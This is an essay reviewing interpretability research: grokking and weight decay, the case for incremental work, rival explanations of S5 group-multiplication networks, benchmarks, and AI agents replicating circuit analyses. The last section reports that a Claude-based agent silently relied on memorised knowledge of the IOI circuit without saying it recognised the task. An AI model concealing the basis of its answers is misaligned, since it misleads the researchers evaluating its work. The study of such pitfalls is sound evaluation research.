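The claim that weight decay causes grokking can mean that weight decay is necessary for grokking, that it is sufficient, that it speeds grokking up, or that it determines which algorithm the network learns.

Grokking does not require weight decay. Even in the experiments by Nanda and colleagues, dropout at a rate of 0.2 or 0.5 produced grokking under all three seeds, while an L1 penalty on the weights never did. However, a network trained with cross-entropy, ordinary arithmetic and little data usually needs something to restrain its logits. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical model, where generalisation can come late without weight decay but regularisation affects whether the network reaches a given test performance. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found weight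 decay to be the main control on whether and when networks grok. This is compatible with the counterexamples, since a factor can dominate in one kind of set-up without being necessary in all of them.

Weight decay isn't sufficient either. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a sweep over its strength for arithmetic modulo 97, with ten seeds at each value:

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Networks that grokked | Average steps to grok |
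|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Too much weight decay prevents the network from learning the task. Grokking also depends on the amount of training data. With $\lambda = 1$, the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs had not generalised after 40,000 epochs, while those trained on 60% or more generalised immediately, without grokking.

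The same table supports the claim that weight decay speeds up grokking, within a range. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) explains why, using exactly solvable linear models. Some changes to the weights don't affect the predictions on the training data, so only weight decay changes the weights in those directions. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, that part of the weights is multiplied by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, so it shrinks to about 37% of its original size in roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, this is 10,000 steps for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1,000 for $\lambda = 1$. The paper also reports that the delay in modular addition follows its predicted scaling. In the table, a tenfold increase in weight decay shortened the time only sixfold, so the rule is approximate. The rule also suggests that the networks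 with $\lambda = 0.01$ might have grokked after 100,000 steps or more.

Even here, shrinking weights may not fully explain grokking. In the runs with $\lambda = 2$, three networks grokked although the weights were about the same size before and after the delay.

Ungrokking is good evidence that weight decay, when it is present, helps determine whether a network memorises or learns a general rule. There is much less evidence that it determines *which* general rule the network learns. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, every network that generalised with weight decay used some version of the trigonometric algorithm. Their dropout networks had embeddings spread over many more frequencies, and at a dropout rate of 0.2 the cosine formula explained only 71–74% of the variance in the logits. But these networks were also slightly worse at the task, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that they needed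 more training. Prieto and colleagues found that the output weights of a StableMax network trained without weight decay were concentrated on a few frequencies, much like those in the original transformer, though they describe this check as very superficial. Architecture has a clearer influence, since it largely determined whether the networks in Zhong and colleagues' study learned the clock or the pizza algorithm.

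### The algorithm and its history

The evidence for the trigonometric algorithm comes from the trained network. The formula predicts the network's logits, and removing the key frequencies destroys its performance. These results would hold even if weight decay played no part in producing the weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also studies networks that represent numbers by frequencies, but it explains how these features emerge by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training amplifies components that happen to start with an advantage.

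The three phases combine a measurement with a causal claim. Restricted and excluded loss show that the general algorithm grew before test performance improved, and the other four seeds showed the same order. Nanda and colleagues inferred that weight decay caused the cleanup because the weights shrank at the same time. They also trained a network without weight decay, and it never formed the circuit, but softmax collapse could have stopped it from learning for a purely numerical reason. Measuring the two losses in a StableMax network would avoid this problem. If the memorised part still disappears while the weights grow, something other than weight decay can cause the cleanup.

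## The case for building on established concepts

Measuring restricted and excluded loss in a StableMax network would be easy to interpret because earlier studies have already tested both the measures and this kind of network. If the result were surprising, there would be few places to look for the reason. Several researchers think that more interpretability work should build on earlier work in this way. Their reasons combine into one argument:

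1. A finding inherits the uncertainty of the concepts and tools behind it.
2. Once others have tested a concept, researchers know some of the ways it fails and have baselines to compare it with.
3. If later researchers use the same concepts on the same problem, they can show that an earlier finding was wrong.
4. Research should therefore usually extend what others have tested, one change at a time.

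### How uncertainty adds up

Suppose a study uses SAE latents to explain how a model does a task. Its conclusion may depend on four assumptions: that the latents match features the network uses, that an SAE trained with another seed would find them too, that ablation leaves the network in a realistic state, and that the faithfulness metric measures the right thing. If each assumption is 80% likely to hold and they are independent, all four hold with probability $0.8^4$, or about 41%.

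Now suppose that earlier tests have raised three of the four to 95%:

| Assumptions | All four hold | If at least one fails, chance that a given 80% assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 80% | 41% | 34% |
| One at 80%, three at 95% | 69% | 64% |

As the last column shows, changing one thing at a time gives researchers a good idea of where to look when the second study goes wrong.

These figures hold only if the assumptions are independent. If they are related, the probability that four assumptions at 80% all hold could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The 41% is also only the chance that all the support for the conclusion is sound. The conclusion could still be true if a tool is faulty. Testing can also lower confidence in a tool, as it did for automatic interpretability scores when transformers with random weights matched the scores of trained ones.

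### Different versions of the argument

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that the field relies too much on intuition, for example when researchers visualise the "important" parts of an input or describe what single neurons mean. They say this has sometimes produced illusory progress, and they want hypotheses that an experiment could refute. The claim that a neuron helps to recognise dogs is hard to refute unless it is restated as a testable prediction, such as that ablating the neuron harms accuracy on dogs more than ablating a random neuron from the same layer.

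Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, apply this standard to newer work. They think causal methods come closer to meeting it, but point out that an intervention often changes several behaviours at once, or works on some inputs but not on similar ones. In their hypothetical example, a translation model is trained on text in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first would show that the model infers gender from profession, and testing on text with the same pattern cannot show which is correct.

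According to a critique on a forum for AI safety researchers, people there reinvent existing ideas under new names. Machine-learning researchers had been writing about "entangled" representations since at least 2012, years before others took up polysemantic neurons and superposition. Groups that use different words for overlapping problems are less likely to notice each other's mistakes. Some commenters disagreed, saying that reframing an old idea can be valuable.

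In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend that researchers coordinate their methods as life scientists do. Their example is the work of Olah and colleagues on curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, where each later step could have exposed a mistake in the one before. The team first generated images that strongly activate each neuron, then traced the connections back from the neurons that seemed to detect curves. These neurons might have been responding to a few particular curved objects, so the team also tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. Finally, one researcher set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, copying the structure the team had found. It responded much like the original, which has about 50,000 parameters.

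Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that researchers should define what an explanation is for before inventing more ways to produce one. They used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three major conferences. By its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined any goal of explanation. They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). An error rate of about 12% could account for much of the 11% figure, but the 77% figure is more reliable.

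These proposals don't all support incremental work, since a researcher who takes definitions seriously may decide to abandon an existing method instead of extending it. Moshkovitz and colleagues also say their criticism is not mainly aimed at people who study the inside of networks for scientific understanding, which is the goal of most work on circuits.

### Two explanations of one kind of network

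Research on group multiplication is a good test of the argument because three teams in turn studied the same task with the same kind of network. The group $S_5$ consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network with a single hidden layer receives two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, and must output $ab$, the rearrangement that results from doing $b$ first and then $a$. There are 14,400 possible input pairs. Modular addition is the same type of task with a different group.

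Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found for modular addition. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. They proposed that the network

1. looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$;
2. multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$;
3. gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\text{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})\big)$, where the trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$.

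The score is highest when $c = ab$. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, the same formula as before apart from the factor of 2.

In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and discarding the rest of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%. They also reported finding the representation matrices in the embeddings and extracting $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden layer. Networks trained with other seeds used the same algorithm but often different representations, so the team saw support for a weak form of universality and evidence against a strong one.

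In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up and trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on the rearrangements of six objects. They reached a different conclusion, finding no matrix multiplication except for one representation in which every matrix is the number 1 or −1.

They found neurons that check where particular objects end up. Imagine five people in numbered seats, and a neuron that helps determine whether $ab$ moves the person in seat 5 to seat 1. First $b$ moves that person to some seat. Then $a$ fills seat 1 with whoever is in some seat. The answer is yes if these are the same seat. The neuron adds one number for each:

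| Seat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if $a$ fills seat 1 from this seat | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number if $b$ moves the person to this seat | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero only when the seats match. If $b$ moves the person to seat 4 and $a$ fills seat 1 from seat 2, the sum is 4, and the neuron's activity counts against any answer that puts this person in seat 1. The ReLU turns negative sums into zero, which would look like a match, so the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed. There are 25 questions of this kind, one for each pair of starting and final seats, and together the answers identify the rearrangement. The rearrangements that fill seat 1 from the same seat form a coset, which gives the explanation its name. The networks also used other kinds of cosets.

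More than 99% of the neurons showed this pattern to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that didn't show it left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on $S_5$. Stander and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value. On their account this should help, because a neuron no longer responds to a negative sum as it does to a match. Accuracy was 100% and the loss fell, an improvement that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

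How could the earlier evidence have looked so good? For one of the two representations in Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the trace has a simple meaning. It is the number of people whom $ab$ and $c$ send to the same seat, minus one:

| How $c$ differs from $ab$ | People sent to the same seat | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | 4 |
| Two people swapped | 3 | 2 |
| Three people rotated | 2 | 1 |
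| All five rotated | 0 | −1 |

A network that only counts shared seats therefore produces the same logits, up to a constant, as one that multiplies matrices. Examining the outputs couldn't distinguish the two explanations, however well the formula fitted. Stander and colleagues argue that the ablations were also consistent with both. Evidence of the matrices inside the network could have settled the question, but they couldn't replicate it.

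### The attempt to unify them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. In the representation from the table above, the five seats correspond to five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and every rearrangement permutes these vectors. The network chooses a direction $v$ and uses how far each vector extends along it. That is where numbers such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 can come from. For two of the vectors, $u$ and $u'$, a neuron computes

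$$\text{ReLU}\big[u^\top\rho(a)\,v - v^\top\rho(b)\,u'\big]$$

Chughtai and colleagues were right that the weights reflect a representation, and Stander and colleagues were right about the cosets. But each neuron subtracts a number that depends on $b$ from one that depends on $a$, without first multiplying the two matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tested the explanation by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, but the minimum will then probably be too low to be useful. Running all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy, so the explanation has to give a high minimum with less computation. For $S_5$, the program ran three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations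 alone.

This is a demanding test, and more than half of the networks don't get a guarantee of 95%. Those networks may work differently, or the program's estimates may be too cautious. The comparison with the earlier explanations also depends on how well rivals turned them into programs, though the researchers who proposed those explanations could write their own versions.

The dispute supports the claim that common concepts make findings easier to contradict. The task and architecture were the same, so a different kind of network could not explain the disagreement. Stander and colleagues say it still took extensive effort to find out why the two interpretations diverged. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) takes its task, model and training set-up from Stander and colleagues' work and adds related problems, such as computing $aba^{-1}$. The work on self-repair similarly built on the backup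 heads in the IOI circuit.

However, Chughtai and colleagues had also followed the advice. They took an algorithm that others had tested on modular addition and extended it to other groups. They could hardly have noticed the problem in the earlier case, which used addition modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, that group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only 0, so it has no useful cosets. Building on tested work made the mistake easier to discover, but didn't prevent it and may have made it more likely.

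### When a tested concept is wrong

Lewis Smith's *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) questions the common assumption that everything a neural network computes can be broken down into features represented as directions. Good evidence that networks represent some features this way doesn't establish the broader claim. If the assumption is false, even careful studies that describe their results in terms of such features will share the error, and agreement between them will be weak evidence that their findings are correct.

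The argument for small steps is weaker when many studies build on the same concept, which may be sensible for each researcher but still risky for the field. If ten studies all depend on one concept that is 80% likely to be right, there is a 20% chance that all ten lose their support. If they depended on ten independent concepts, each 80% likely to be right, that chance would be about one in ten million.

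A related worry is that people may lack the right concepts to describe what a network does. Kästner and Crook reply that forming new concepts is an ordinary part of science and that biologists have repeatedly done so. This is reasonable if researchers know they are missing a concept, but it helps less when a familiar one seems to fit, as the matrix account did.

A better reply is to be stricter about what counts as tested. Supporting examples alone are a weak test of a concept. Researchers also need to compare it with an alternative that could have done better, for example cosets with matrices, or a trained SAE with one that has random directions. They can also keep the problem fixed while changing the concept. Stander and colleagues brought a new explanation to an old task, which was enough to show what the old explanation had missed. The advice to change one thing at a time is more convincing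 if it allows researchers to change the concept.

### Does a young field need larger changes?

Madsen and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) that the field should look beyond its two usual approaches: building models that people can understand from the start, and explaining ordinary models afterwards. If these approaches are badly flawed, small improvements to them will waste time.

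Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a similar objection, that in deep learning the methods came first and much of the theory is still missing. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could see prediction errors fall, while explainability has none. This reply is persuasive for methods that people judge by whether the explanation looks sensible. It applies less to work like the group networks, where researchers can measure progress as higher guaranteed accuracy for less computation. They can then test radical ideas and learn fairly quickly whether they work.

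Working in small steps also tends to keep researchers on problems that can be studied that way. Stander and colleagues worked with a small network, could examine every possible input and had well-developed mathematics for the task. They point out that researchers who study real-world models have none of these advantages. A field that values comparison above everything could learn a great deal about $S_5$ without learning much about the models people use.

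The concepts, tasks and measures of a new paradigm often come together, so researchers can't change them one at a time. But its supporters can apply both the new paradigm and the old method to at least one old problem. If the new paradigm explains nothing that the old method missed, they should at least be able to state its purpose.

### Tools that help before anyone understands them

Engineers often use things that work before they have a theory of why, and explanation methods can likewise be worth using for their results even if nobody agrees on what an explanation is. Lee and colleagues cite a model that assesses knee arthritis from X-rays using concepts that medical experts supply. It performed significantly better once experts had corrected its predictions. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and about 76% said that explanation methods had helped them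 moderately or significantly in a recent project.

But in the same survey, 44% of respondents said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and about 24% either hadn't evaluated whether it was faithful to the model or had assumed that it was. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who found the methods useful may have been more likely to take part, and that earlier research found some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

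A method's practical success is good evidence that it is useful, but not that it correctly describes a model's mechanism. In *CircuitSteer*, for example, the circuits behind the steering vectors were unstable. A practical test also needs an established baseline, because a tool that helps may help less than a simpler one. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies in which explanations based on SAEs were worse at steering models than simpler methods. The objection therefore holds for engineering, where researchers can work without settled foundations as long as they compare their methods with established baselines.

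### Benchmarks and registered predictions

Shared benchmarks make such comparisons routine. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests competing methods on the same models and tasks. One part scores how well they find circuits, and the other scores how well they locate a particular variable inside the network. On the second, SAE features did no better than neurons, while a method that learns directions from supervision did best. Without the neuron baseline, readers might have mistaken a respectable SAE score for a success.

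The result is evidence against using SAEs to find variables that researchers have already named. It is weaker evidence about using them to discover unexpected features, because a benchmark can only give credit for answers that its designers thought of. A benchmark can also preserve a mistake. The three circuit-finding methods that Miller and colleagues re-examined had scored lower because the reference answer was based on a different kind of ablation.

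Preregistering an analysis plan stops researchers from choosing whichever settings turn out to give the best result. Mahale's study of 15,840 analyses shows that this is practical when the steps are fixed. Discovery is harder to plan. Nobody could have preregistered the discovery of the cosets, for example, because Stander and colleagues noticed them only after looking closely at the values entering individual neurons.

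A team can separate exploration from testing, though. With 128 networks, it could explore ten, write down a prediction of what happens when the absolute value replaces the ReLU, and test it on the other 118. Reporting how stable a circuit is under resampling would take only computing time. Neither practice requires agreement on what a feature is, so a supporter of a new paradigm could adopt both.

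### Replication by AI agents

Few people want to spend months repeating someone else's circuit analysis, so giving the job to AI agents is appealing. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* on six published analyses, including that of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, received example prompts and a list of the circuit's components, and had to work out what each component does. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations, read off which tokens an intermediate state favours, and write new prompts to test its ideas. A second language model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones.

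The agent did fairly well but rarely matched the experts completely. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and couldn't run further experiments, did about as well. The agent's follow-up experiments therefore made little difference to the score, although Haklay and colleagues point out that scoring only the final answer doesn't measure the quality of the research that led to it.

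A more basic problem was that Claude already knew much of the IOI circuit. When Haklay and colleagues asked it to describe the circuit without running any experiments, it listed the classes of heads with their layer and head numbers, although it gave five duplicate token heads where Wang and colleagues report three. During the analysis itself, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect this prior knowledge.

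To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled versions of them. If Claude were only reciting from memory, the noise shouldn't affect its score. The score hardly changed until the mixture was about 70% noise, then fell sharply, so Claude was using the evidence at least in part. The steady score below that level is harder to interpret, because Claude may have recovered the real pattern through the noise or filled the gaps from memory.

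Guessing, like recitation, can give the right answer without any research. In a task where a model tracks which object is in which box, Claude didn't say it knew the published circuit, but it guessed a similar algorithm. Only a few kinds of attention head are well known, so a good guess will often match the published circuit.

Some of the published answers are doubtful too. An earlier study labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with the label would have lost marks, even though its description may have been better.

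They therefore propose a test that doesn't use published descriptions. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. A grouping scores high if heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published IOI groups score 0.21, random groups average −0.28 and the agent's groups average 0.03. For a task about the colours of objects, the published groups score only 0.02, another reason not to treat expert labels as the truth.

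The swap test removes the need for a judge, but an agent could still get the full 0.21 by reciting the published IOI groups from memory. A retrained GPT-2 small would be a better test, because the head numbers would be arbitrary and knowing about head 9.9 would not help. Claude could still guess that some heads move names, so it should also have to identify them and predict the effect of ablating them.
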